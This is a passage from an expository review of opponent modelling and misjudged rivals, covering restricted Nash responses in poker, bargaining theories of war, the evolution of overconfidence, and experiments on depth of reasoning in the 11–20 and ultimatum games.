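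Suppose the forecast rests on an account with a probability of 0.375, like the one about supplies. Acting on the forecast would earn 0.025 a round against the first kind of rival and lose 0.475 a round against the second. An agent that mistook its confidence of 0.90 in the account for the account's probability would expect to earn 0.26 a round even against the second kind, so it would act on the forecast.

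The agent could hedge by showing heads 75% of the time. It would then earn 0.2 a round if the forecast is right and lose 0.5 a round at worst, half of what it would earn or lose by always showing heads. Hedging in this game always reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. The tradeoff is better in games with many decisions, because an agent can exploit some of the rival's habits without exposing itself much.

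### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed a method for finding such compromises in poker. They imagine a player who has studied an old version of a poker program and must now face a new one. The player expects the new version to play 75% of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. The method has four steps:

1. Record how often the rival takes each action in each situation, and use these frequencies as a model of its strategy.
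2. Choose p, the weight to place on the model (0.75 in the example).
3. Change the rules of the game. Before each hand, a chance event obliges the rival to follow the model with probability p and otherwise leaves it free to play as it likes. Only the rival sees the result, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) makes explicit in its restatement.
4. Find an equilibrium of the changed game. The focal agent's strategy in it is the restricted Nash response.

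The focal agent doesn't know whether the rival is free, so it needs one strategy that profits from the model and also holds up against a free rival that plays the best reply. At p = 0 this strategy is ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is the best response to the model. In matching pennies, the method switches from random play to always showing heads at p = 0.71. This is the same threshold as before, because a free rival would win every round against an agent that always showed heads.

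A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does than equilibrium play against a perfect counter-strategy. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted response does. The free rival already holds the restricted response to its lowest possible payoff, so an alternative that is no more exploitable would do at least as well against that rival. If the alternative also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the changed game overall, which is impossible because the restricted response is a best response there.

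Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed. The table compares three strategies for playing against A80, a weak program, and shows how each does when the opponent is not A80. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. They chose p so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100.

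| Strategy | Against A80 | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A80 | 1,048 | −148 | −557 |
| Restricted response to the model of A80 | 293 | 46 | −29 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 41 | 56 | 0 |

The best response to A80 lost to all seven other programs, including one so weak that a perfect counter-strategy could win more than 2,000 from it. The restricted response gave up most of the gain against A80 but avoided almost all of the losses to the others. On average, it earned slightly less than the equilibrium strategy, which uses no model of its opponent.

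Suppose an agent thinks it may be facing A80 and, if not, is equally likely to be facing any of the other seven programs. On these results, the equilibrium strategy earns most if the chance of A80 is below about 16%, the restricted response earns most between 16% and 30%, and the best response earns most above 30%. These thresholds are low because the programs played fixed strategies and none tried to exploit a mistaken model. A rival that did try would win far more against the best response.

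Johanson and colleagues also tested players that switched among four prepared counter-strategies during a match. Against two programs that other teams had written and that were not used in the preparation, the player with restricted responses won more than the equilibrium strategy did, while the player with best responses did badly.

### When the model is wrong

The theorem concerns what a strategy wins against the model of a rival, which can differ from what it wins against the rival itself. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, measured this difference with a version of Orange, a program that plays a little too aggressively. As they raised p, the restricted responses won more against their model of Orange but eventually did markedly worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, a higher p made the strategies easier to exploit and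 less profitable.

The way they collected the observations also mattered. A million games of Orange against itself were useless, because Orange never entered many of the situations that a different opponent would create. The model assumed a default action in those situations, so the counter-strategy was designed to exploit habits that Orange didn't have. Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data biased response, sets the weight on the model separately for each situation, according to how much confidence the data there justify.

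They could detect these errors because Orange is a program, which gave them access to its true strategy as well as their model of it and the resulting play. Their model, however, is a table of how often Orange bets, calls or folds. It attributes no beliefs to Orange, so it is a much simpler account of a mind than the ones in ToM-U.

More data does not always correct a model. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that existing methods do not guarantee that the model approaches the rival's true strategy, even if the rival never changes and play continues forever. He offers an algorithm that guarantees this, provided the observations are informative enough. An agent can also avoid committing to one model. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a player that keeps a set of strategies likely to include the rival's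 real one, and applies the idea to rock-paper-scissors and to a table tennis robot returning serves.

### Checking the strategy instead of the model

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, accept that the model of the rival may be wrong and check the strategy instead. Their program looks for actions that the rival takes more or less often than an equilibrium player would, and ignores any difference that the data do not yet confirm. It builds a cautious model from the confirmed differences and computes a restricted response to it. Before using this strategy, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards it if that amount exceeds a preset limit. This check does not use the model, so a mistaken model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot raise its expected loss above the limit.

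The main tests matched the program against 24 flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand. The program gained 0.209 chips a hand, about 18% of what a player who knew each opponent's exact strategy would have gained. A simpler player used the same detection method but switched at random between equilibrium play and the best response to its model. It gained slightly more, 0.227 chips a hand, but a perfect opponent could have won as much as 2.04 chips a hand from it.

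The program also faced a rival that showed an obvious weakness, then switched to the best reply once the program began to exploit it. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while the same program without the limit lost 1.25.

This safety also made the program miss real weaknesses. Twelve of the opponents departed slightly from equilibrium at many points instead of making one large blunder, and the program acted against only one of them within 800 hands. With different detector settings and 5,000 hands, it acted against seven. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a player who knew about them. The program won nothing from these blunders because the situations where they occurred came up too rarely for it to confirm them.

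Researchers disagree about how much exposure counts as safe. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) start from the strict standard that a player must never expect to earn less than equilibrium play guarantees. In matching pennies, a player meets this standard only by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. In large games such as no-limit hold'em, players have only approximate equilibria, so Jeary and Turrini measure safety against the worst-case result of the strategy a player already has. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) also consider the strict standard too demanding, because in practice even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable.

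A rival may also change its habits after the agent has learned them. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives its program a fixed allowance for departing from a safe strategy over a whole session. Before each decision, the program estimates what a departure could lose now and what it might gain by saving the allowance for later. If the rival's recent actions differ too much from its earlier ones, the program returns to the safe strategy. In Leduc hold'em, it took 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future. The allowance limits how far the program's play can depart from the safe strategy, but this doesn't necessarily limit its losses. Protection against losses depends partly on trial sessions, whose opponents may not resemble a new kind of rival.

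Li and Huang's guarantee is firmer but applies only to two-player zero-sum games small enough for a computer to search completely. It also assumes that the program has the rules and payoffs right, so it doesn't protect an agent that is wrong about which game it is playing. In most real conflicts, the strategy that would hurt the focal agent most would also hurt the rival, so preparing for the worst case can mean preparing for something the rival has no reason to do. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted response to such conflicts by assuming that each opponent behaves as modeled with some probability and otherwise does what is best for itself.

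## Bargaining theory: how wrong estimates of strength can cause a fight

Two states in dispute over a province can divide it without fighting. If they fight, they still end up with some division, but they also lose lives and money in the war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them from agreeing on a division beforehand and avoiding those losses.

Game theorists usually represent uncertainty about a rival with games of incomplete information, in which a player does not know its rival's type. John Harsanyi introduced these games in 1967 and 1968. His games open with a chance move that draws each player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know (the common prior). Each player sees only its own type. Not knowing a rival's type is then like not knowing an opponent's hand in a card game. Each player can work out how likely each type is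 and revise those probabilities as the rival acts.

Harsanyi also held that two rational agents with the same information should assign the same probabilities. On this view, rational rivals can disagree about who would win only if they have different information.

### The settlement both sides should prefer

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize and each side loses 10 from the fighting. A side that thinks its chance of winning is p expects to gain 100p − 10 from a fight, so it refuses any settlement that gives it less.

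| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | A's minimum | B's minimum | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

In the first row, the two sides agree on the odds, and the 20 left to share is what they save by not fighting. In the third, their estimates add up to 1.3 and their demands to 110, so no division of the prize satisfies both. In general, for a prize V, estimates pA and pB, and costs cA and cB, no settlement acceptable to both sides exists if

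(pA + pB − 1)·V > cA + cB

The term in brackets is the excess optimism. In the third row it is 0.3, and 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than the joint cost of 20. With this prize and these costs, a settlement acceptable to both sides exists only if their estimates add up to 1.2 or less. A higher joint cost would raise that limit, so the sides could make larger errors and still have a settlement they would both accept.

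The condition does not include the true chance of winning. If both sides put A's chance at 0.55 when it is really 0.8, they can still settle, but A will get at most 65 when fighting would have been worth 70. In the third row, if A's true chance is 0.7, A's estimate is correct and B's error alone rules out a settlement. They fight, and on average A receives 60 and B receives 20, although B had refused to accept less than 50.

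Fearon proved that there is a settlement both sides prefer to fighting if they agree on the odds, can divide the prize finely enough and do not like gambling for its own sake. He doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because rivals can add money or other issues to the bargain, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. He thought rational states could end up at war in two main ways. The first is a commitment problem, in which one side may later have reason to break the agreement. This can happen even if every estimate is correct. The second is private information combined with a motive to misstate it.

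### Why the two sides do not pool what they know

Fearon lists three reasons why rivals might disagree about the odds. Leaders may believe flattering stories about their own soldiers. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Or each side may know something the other does not. Only this third reason is compatible with full rationality in Harsanyi's sense. But private information alone does not explain a fight, because both sides could gain by sharing it and settling.

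The two sides also want a larger share of the prize, so they have a motive to mislead. If A would demand less after hearing that B is strong, a weak B would say it is strong too, and A would learn nothing. Fearon shows that when statements carry no penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, unless A chooses among demands at random. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A strong side may also hide its strength, because a rival that learned of its war plans could prepare for them.

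B can make its claim credible by doing something a weak side would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops in a way that makes it hard to back down. A can infer strength from this because it creates a real risk of war, which a strong side fears less. B's attempt to correct A's estimate can therefore start the fight.

A may also accept the risk of a fight knowingly. Suppose B would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong. A can make one offer, which B must accept or answer by fighting. A strong B expects 60 from a fight and a weak B expects 20, so A has two sensible offers:

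- If A offers 60, both types accept, and A keeps 40.
- If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A gets 20 on average. Overall, A expects 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44.

A therefore offers 20, even though it thinks a fight is more likely than not. It would make the safe offer only if it thought the chance that B is strong was above two thirds.

A's belief is calibrated if 60% of such rivals are strong. A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, while a strong B correctly puts its chance at 0.7. The excess optimism is 0.46 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.16. Since 0.16 × 100 = 16 is less than the joint cost of 20, both sides would expect to do better with any settlement that gives B between 60 and 64 than with a fight. They fight anyway because A tries to get more than such a settlement would give it. So excess optimism can cause a fight even when it is too small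 to rule out a settlement acceptable to both sides.

In another of Fearon's models, the rivals agree on their odds of winning, but A does not know how much B minds the cost of fighting. Unless A's own costs are too high, its best demand again carries some risk of war.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the paper's example, A makes the same offer every time, and whether war follows depends on which type of B it happens to face.

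### Whether optimism can survive the decision to fight

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this the mutual optimism explanation. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that mutual optimism could not lead rational rivals to fight, because each would treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence of strength.

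Their argument is related to a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two rational people share a prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence.

If A and B have a common prior, their estimates of A's chance of winning cannot differ when both estimates are common knowledge. Suppose it were common knowledge that A's estimate is 0.7 and B's is 0.4. There would then be a set of possible situations in which A's estimate is 0.7 whatever A privately knows, so A's average chance of winning across the set would be 0.7. In the same set, B's estimate is 0.4 whatever B privately knows, so the average would also have to be 0.4. This is impossible because a common prior gives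 only one average for the set.

Rivals rarely reveal their estimates so openly. Fey and Ramsay's argument requires only that the decision to fight be common knowledge, and they illustrate it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look at their own number and decide whether to bet that it is higher than the other's. The bet takes place only if both agree. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee.

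If Alice rolls a 4, she beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so the bet looks worthwhile. But Bob would not bet on a 3 or lower. If he agrees to bet, the best Alice can hope for is a tie, so she should refuse, and by the same reasoning Bob should refuse with a 4. A player with a 5 should then refuse too, because anyone still willing to bet has a 5 or a 6. That leaves only players with 6s, who would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody bets.

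Fey and Ramsay's theorem applies this reasoning to armies. Consider all the situations in which A and B would fight. On average across them, A must win at least its share of a settlement plus its cost of fighting, or it would have settled. The same is true of B. Their winnings add up to 100, and so do their shares of a settlement. Their combined cost of fighting is 20, so adding the two requirements gives 100 ≥ 100 + 20, which is impossible.

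Under the theorem, war remains impossible even if leaders ignore bad news or fail to notice what silence implies, as long as they never rule out the true situation and their information is nested. Information is nested if, for any two sets of situations a leader might consider possible, either the sets do not overlap or one contains the other. War becomes possible again if the rivals start from different priors, because they may then disagree even with the same information.

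Fey and Ramsay also assume that either side can stop the war by choosing to negotiate, and that the terms do not depend on what either side has done in the crisis. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this lets one side impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. In their example, rescaled here to a prize of 100, each side has an even chance of winning and loses 25 in a fight either way, so each expects 25 from fighting. The settlement gives one side 80 and the other 20. The side with 20 would rather fight but cannot, because the other side chooses to negotiate. Both sides know everything in this example, so the absence of war has nothing to do with their beliefs.

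Slantchev and Tarar instead use a model like the one above, in which A offers B either 20 or 60. They call A optimistic if it is so confident B is weak that it offers only 20, and they call B optimistic if B is strong. War then occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay had already considered this kind of model. Once B refuses the low offer, A knows that B is strong and would offer 60, but the model's rules do not allow it. Only one side is still optimistic just before the war. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two sides had a hotline, one of them would call with an offer that the other would accept.

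Slantchev and Tarar reply that this holds only if B has just two types. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, A considers all three equally likely, and a fight still costs each side 10. A's best offer is 15, which only the weakest type accepts. If B refuses and A can make one final offer, A's best offer is then 40, which the strongest type would also refuse. A is therefore still optimistic enough to risk war after the first refusal. However, this calculation assumes that only the two stronger types refuse the first offer, and the weakest type would have reason to refuse it too if it expected a better one.

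They also argue that a hotline would lead to absurd results. If A could answer every refusal by reopening talks, B could never carry out its threat to fight. A would never need to concede anything, and B would have to accept the existing division even if it would get more by fighting.

Slantchev and Tarar see another difference between bets and crises. A person with a good hand tries to hide that hand so that the other will bet, while a person with a bad hand does not want to bet, so agreeing to bet is good evidence of a good hand. In a crisis, a strong side wants to reveal its strength because that may bring better terms without a fight. A weak side wants to appear strong for the same reason, so a rival that seems willing to fight may be bluffing.

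The two results are compatible because they concern games with different rules. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption that both sides must accept a settlement fits most disputes between states better. But their definition of optimism is broad enough to cover A in the earlier example, which put its own chance of winning at only 0.46 and would rather have given B 62 than fought. Fey and Ramsay later argued in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) that where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for one.

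The dispute affects when an investigator should measure an estimate. In the example with two types, A overestimates its chance against a strong B when it makes the offer, but its estimate is correct after B refuses. An investigator who recorded A's beliefs only just before the fighting would find no error, even though the earlier error caused the fight.

### How overconfidence could evolve

Fey and Ramsay's main theorem and Slantchev and Tarar's model both assume that rivals draw rational conclusions from a common prior. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2011) asked whether natural selection might instead favour individuals who overestimate their own strength.

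In Johnson and Fowler's model, two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it unharmed. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each claims the resource if it believes it is stronger, but it can misjudge its rival's strength. Johnson and Fowler found that selection favours overconfidence if the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from a fight.

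Overconfidence can benefit an agent because its rival may not claim the resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100 units, the rival claims it half the time, and the agent would win 40% of fights. An agent that knows it is probably weaker makes no claim and gets nothing. An overconfident agent claims the resource, and if a fight does it 20 units of harm, it gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 60 units on average. If a fight does it 200 units of harm, it loses 30 units on average.

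The advantage of overconfidence depends on uncertainty. If everyone else could see who was stronger, the stronger individual would always make a claim, and an overconfident weaker one would only be harmed by fights it was certain to lose. The advantage can also disappear as overconfidence spreads. With a fighting penalty of 50, the overconfident agent gains 45 on average against a rival that makes a claim half the time but loses 10 against one that always does.

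One objection is that these gains come from the rule for making claims, which ignores what is at stake. An agent that knew its chance was 0.4 and weighed the payoffs would also claim the resource when a fight cost 20, but would hold back when it cost 200. Selection acts on behaviour, so it could favour boldness without favouring false beliefs. A second objection is that the individuals cannot divide the resource. Where rivals can bargain, the same overconfidence could prevent a settlement that both would prefer to a fight.

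### What a rival can do and what it would do

An agent can judge its rival's strength correctly and still be wrong about whether the rival would use it. Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, separates errors about capability (which moves a rival can make) from errors about intention (which of those moves it would want to make). A graph model represents a conflict as a set of states joined by each side's possible moves. To use one, an analyst needs only each side's ranking of the states, not probabilities or numerical payoffs.

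Suppose A is thinking of seizing a border town. Under a test called general metarationality, A has reason not to seize it if B could respond in a way that left A no better off. A second test, sequential stability, also requires that B would want to respond that way. Kato proves that an error about B's intentions can change the result of only the second test, while an error about B's capability can change the results of both. If A is wrong about its own capability, it may also not realize that it could seize the town.

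Evidence that B can retaliate, or wants to, can only make A more cautious, and evidence against either can only make A bolder, even if the evidence is false. When the evidence conflicts, the result depends on how A resolves the contradiction. In one of Kato's examples, a third party gives mixed signs about which of two powers it would side with. If both powers treat a disputed threat as real, each has reason to hold back, so their mistaken estimates help to keep the peace even though the third party would not act against either.

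Kato illustrates the distinction with the negotiations that produced the DVD in 1995. Two groups of companies had rival disc formats, and both needed the support of computer makers, notably IBM. The computer makers could always punish a group that launched its format alone, by refusing to support it or by backing the other format. On the capability test, neither group ever had reason to launch. In Kato's reconstruction, however, the group that included Toshiba came to believe during the summer that the computer makers would support its format, so a launch seemed safe. It changed its view in September, when IBM said it would endorse a compromise. Kato inferred the companies' preferences, and the evidence for that summer's private messages comes from a second-hand account and a later retrospective.

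The model assumes that moves do not change beliefs, so the focal agent learns nothing from a rival's decision to fight. The model therefore leaves out the inference that Fey and Ramsay's argument depends on. It also assumes that agents never discard evidence, so an agent that catches a source lying cannot stop believing what the source told it earlier.

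## Misjudging how deeply a rival reasons: simulations and human experiments

A rival's capacity includes how deeply it reasons, and an agent can lose by either overestimating or underestimating that depth. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, devised a game in which the loss is easy to calculate. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive the amount they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more shekels.

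The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 takes one step of reasoning and asks for 19. Two steps lead to 18 and three to 17. Against a rival who asks for 20, asking for 19 earns 39. A player who thinks this rival takes two steps expects a request of 18, so he asks for 17 and earns 17. If the rival does take two steps, a player who thinks the rival takes none asks for 19 and earns 19, when asking for 17 would have earned 37.

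Overestimating the rival by two steps therefore costs 22 shekels here, and underestimating it by two costs 18. Most of the loss is the missed bonus, so an error of one step costs about as much as an error of three. The game is gentler than a real conflict because the experimenter, not the other player, pays the bonus. This also makes the results easier to interpret, since players have no reason to hold back out of kindness.

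### How many steps people take

Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random with the probabilities in the second column. The last column shows what each request would earn on average against one of these students, calculated here from the students' requests.

| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings |
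|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

Few students went beyond three steps, and against these opponents three steps earned the most. Four would have earned slightly less, and five would have earned less than the 20 shekels anyone could get for certain.

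In two variants of the game, the most common choice was 19, one step short of 18, which would have earned more on average. The first variant, with 72 students, also paid the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11, which made 20 a more attractive starting point. In this variant, 47% of the students asked for 19, which earned 21.6 on average, while 18 would have earned 27.4. In the second, with 53 students, a player who chose 20 received 20, and every other choice paid 17 plus any bonus, so steps after the first cost nothing. Still, 40% chose 19, which earned 20 on average, while 18 would have earned 25.

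Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop because they do not expect others to take more than two steps. The explanations that students wrote after choosing partly support this. Almost all who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described this kind of reasoning, and only one student described a fourth step. Six students noticed that the chain of best replies runs down to 11 and then returns to 20, so some seem to have understood more of the game than their requests showed.

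However, a low request does not always reflect deep thought, since students who asked for 16 or less often said they had guessed. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, also found little depth of reasoning, even when people played repeatedly, but time pressure brought play closer to equilibrium. They think this may be a coincidence, because hurried players rely on intuition and feel less drawn to the high numbers. Someone who judged depth by the requests alone could therefore mistake hurried players for deep reasoners.

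### Agents that reason too deeply

Researchers can set an agent's depth of reasoning in a simulation, but they have to infer a person's. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) paired agents of different depths, which they number from −1, in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If it rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

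| Depth | Agent | What it considers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Sender | Nothing about the receiver's mind |
| 0 | Receiver | Which kind of depth −1 sender it faces |
| 1 | Sender | What a depth 0 receiver will believe about it |
| 2 | Receiver | How a depth 1 sender will try to mislead it |

Some depth −1 senders make random offers. Responsive ones start near zero, then offer less after an acceptance and more after a rejection, up to a limit. A depth 0 receiver can usually tell the two kinds apart from the first offer. It rejects a responsive sender's offers until they stop improving. It accepts any worthwhile offer from a random sender, because a rejection would not change the next offer.

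A depth 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4, which a responsive sender would be very unlikely to make, and then offers as little as it can. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other particular sequence, so the run gives it no reason to doubt that the sender is random. A depth 2 receiver anticipates this trick and rejects low offers to pass for a receiver that is harder to satisfy, which leads some senders to offer more.

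In these pairings, the agent that reasons one step further than its rival benefits. Problems arise when an agent overestimates how deeply its rival reasons, which Alon and colleagues call over-mentalising. They give the example of a friend who does not wave back at you in the street. He may not have seen you, but you might conclude that he chose to ignore you, or even that he followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you.

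The depth 2 receiver makes a similar mistake. It expects a sender to be either random or a depth 1 schemer, and it knows that the schemer imitates randomness. It therefore suspects malice in random offers and takes five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while the depth 0 receiver takes two.

The over-mentalising receiver loses more against a responsive sender, which its model does not include. The sender's first offers are too low for a schemer posing as random, so the receiver concludes that they are random and accepts most of them. In a simplified example, a sender starts at 0.1 and adds 0.1 after each rejection until it reaches 0.4. A receiver that always accepts earns 1.2 over 12 rounds, while one that rejects the first three offers and accepts the rest earns 3.6. The over-mentalising receiver never makes the rejections that would reveal how the sender responds.

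Alon and colleagues attribute the loss to false beliefs about malicious trickery. In this pairing, though, the receiver accepts low offers because it believes the sender cannot be influenced. Both errors occur because the receiver reasons too deeply, but only the false belief about trickery resembles suspicion.

The suspicion also depends on the receiver taking the odd behaviour as intended. In the main simulations, agents nearly always choose what they judge best, so an odd offer looks deliberate. When Alon and colleagues made all the agents' choices much noisier, the depth 2 receiver still mistook a random sender for a depth 1 sender, but now for a benign one that carried out its plans erratically.

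Alon and colleagues propose over-mentalising as an explanation of paranoia, but they studied simulated agents, not people. They suggest testing this by having people play against computer senders whose depth of reasoning is known. If they are right, people prone to paranoia will respond to simple senders as if they were scheming, but will do as well as anyone else against senders that are.

The depth 2 receiver in the simulations has to assume that any strategic sender reasons exactly one step below it, so the results do not show that the ability to reason deeply is itself harmful. In ToM-U, by contrast, a deep reasoner can treat a simple rival as simple. Alon and colleagues suggest addressing the receiver's restriction by having the agent consider rivals of several depths at once, which takes more computation.

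De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017), in *Negotiating with Other Minds*, studied a setting in which deeper reasoning helps. Their simulated agents traded coloured chips that they needed to reach goals on a board, and neither agent knew the other's goal. Agents gained little by reasoning about their partner's goals, but a great deal by also considering how the partner would interpret their offers, because they could then use offers to communicate what they wanted. In the ultimatum simulations, the same extra step served mainly to deceive or to resist deception, so its value depends partly on whether the agent benefits from being understood.

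### Noticing a rival that one cannot model

A shallow agent, by contrast, cannot represent a rival that reasons more deeply than it does, but it may still notice that something is wrong. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) compare such an agent to an ant guarding its colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guard doesn't need to understand the disguise if it notices that the newcomer eats but does no work.

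They tested the idea in the ultimatum game, where a depth 1 sender posing as random kept between 40% and 70% more than the depth 0 receiver expected. They gave the receiver two checks to run on each kind of sender it knows about:

1. **Are the offers typical of this kind of sender?** One version of the check simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a long run of identical low offers stands out.
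2. **Is the receiver's total reward typical?** The receiver compares what it has earned so far with what it would expect to earn from this kind of sender.

The first check detects patterns that the receiver's ordinary reasoning misses. A random sender is as likely to produce a run of identical offers as any other single sequence, but most random sequences contain a mix of offers.

The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. Once it has ruled out every kind, it rejects all further offers, which leaves both sides with nothing. This threat works because the deeper sender can predict it. In the simulations, the sender still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and give away more in total to avoid triggering this rejection.

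The alarm can also hurt the receiver. With strict settings, the receiver sometimes mistakes a genuinely random sender for one pretending to be random and stops accepting offers that it should take. Against one of the two depth 1 senders, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half. The gap between the two sides' earnings shrinks overall, but the receiver does not always earn more as a result, since a breakdown also brings the sender's earnings to zero.

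An alarm also doesn't show what triggered it. Alon and colleagues assume that the receiver's model is wrong only about the sender's depth. In a real conflict, the model could equally be wrong about what the rival wants, and the same alarm would lead the agent to punish a harmless rival with unusual tastes. They also point out that an oversensitive alarm could make an agent see deception everywhere, even if the agent doesn't reason too deeply about others.

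### Changing what people believe about their opponents

If people choose their depth of reasoning to suit their opponents, they should play differently when told their opponents are cleverer. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 329 students in New York and British Columbia. Each student was in a group of eight and chose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won $10.

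Random choices average 50, so one step of reasoning leads to about 33, two steps to about 22 and three to about 15. If everyone reasons without limit, they all choose 0. Agranov and colleagues assigned 91 students to play against each other, 99 to play against economics graduate students with training in such games, and 85 to play against seven computers that chose at random. The graduate students had made their choices a few days earlier. The table shows the share of students whose choices fell close to the number for each depth of reasoning.

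| | Other students | Graduate students | Random computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median choice | 33 | 27 | 33 |
| No steps | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| One step | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Two steps | 18% | 20% | – |
| Three steps | 8% | 5% | – |
| Unlimited steps | 0% | 10% | – |
| Unclassified | 41% | 35% | 42% |

Students playing against the computers cannot gain from a second step of reasoning, because the computers choose at random. The best choice is 31.8, slightly below 33 because the student's own number counts towards the average. Choices clustered around one step among students facing the computers but were spread over several steps among students facing each other. The two groups had the same median choice, so comparing only the medians would have missed the effect.

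Agranov and colleagues then asked another 54 students to choose a number against each of eight groups of opponents, from seven computers to seven graduate students. The average choice fell as graduate students replaced computers. A little more than half the students seemed to choose at random throughout, while the others adjusted to their opponents. Because the same students made all eight choices, differences in ability between groups of students cannot explain the fall.

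*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) offers a theory of how ability and belief together determine how many steps of reasoning a player uses. A player keeps thinking as long as the next step seems worth the mental effort. The effort depends on the player and the value of a step depends on the payoffs, so the same person may think further when more money is at stake. This limits how many steps he can use, and the number he uses depends on how many he expects from his opponent.

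Take a player of the 11–20 game who has worked out five steps:

- If he thinks the opponent reasons more deeply than he does, he uses all five and asks for 15.
- If he thinks the opponent has worked out only three steps and will use them all, he uses four and asks for 16.
- If he thinks this opponent expects him to take only one step, he expects the opponent to take two. He then uses three and asks for 17.

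His ability is the same in all three cases. Only the first request reveals it, so a researcher who wants to measure someone's ability should match him with an opponent he believes to be better.

Alaoui and Penta tested the theory on 120 students in Barcelona with a modified 11–20 game, in which players who tie each receive 10 extra tokens. They labelled half the students by field of study, as "humanities" or "math and sciences", and the other half by test score, as "high" or "low". Each student played against someone with the same label and against someone with the other label. In a third condition, a mathematics student, for example, played against the number a humanities student had chosen against another humanities student. This changed what the opponent had believed about their own rival, but not the opponent's label. The students learned their results only at the end, so they could not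 adjust to feedback.

The students generally used more steps when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated and when the bonus was larger. Changing the opponent had more effect when the bonus was small. Their choices also fitted the predictions about what players think their opponents believe.

A larger bonus could also lead players to make lower requests without thinking any harder, because it makes a lower request worthwhile for someone who is less sure what his opponent will do. Leaving ties aside, a player who asks for 18 instead of a certain 20 gains on average if the opponent has more than a 10% chance of asking for 19. With a bonus of 80, a chance above 2.5% would be enough. The comparison between opponents does not have this problem, because the payoffs stay the same.

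### Starting from one's own mind

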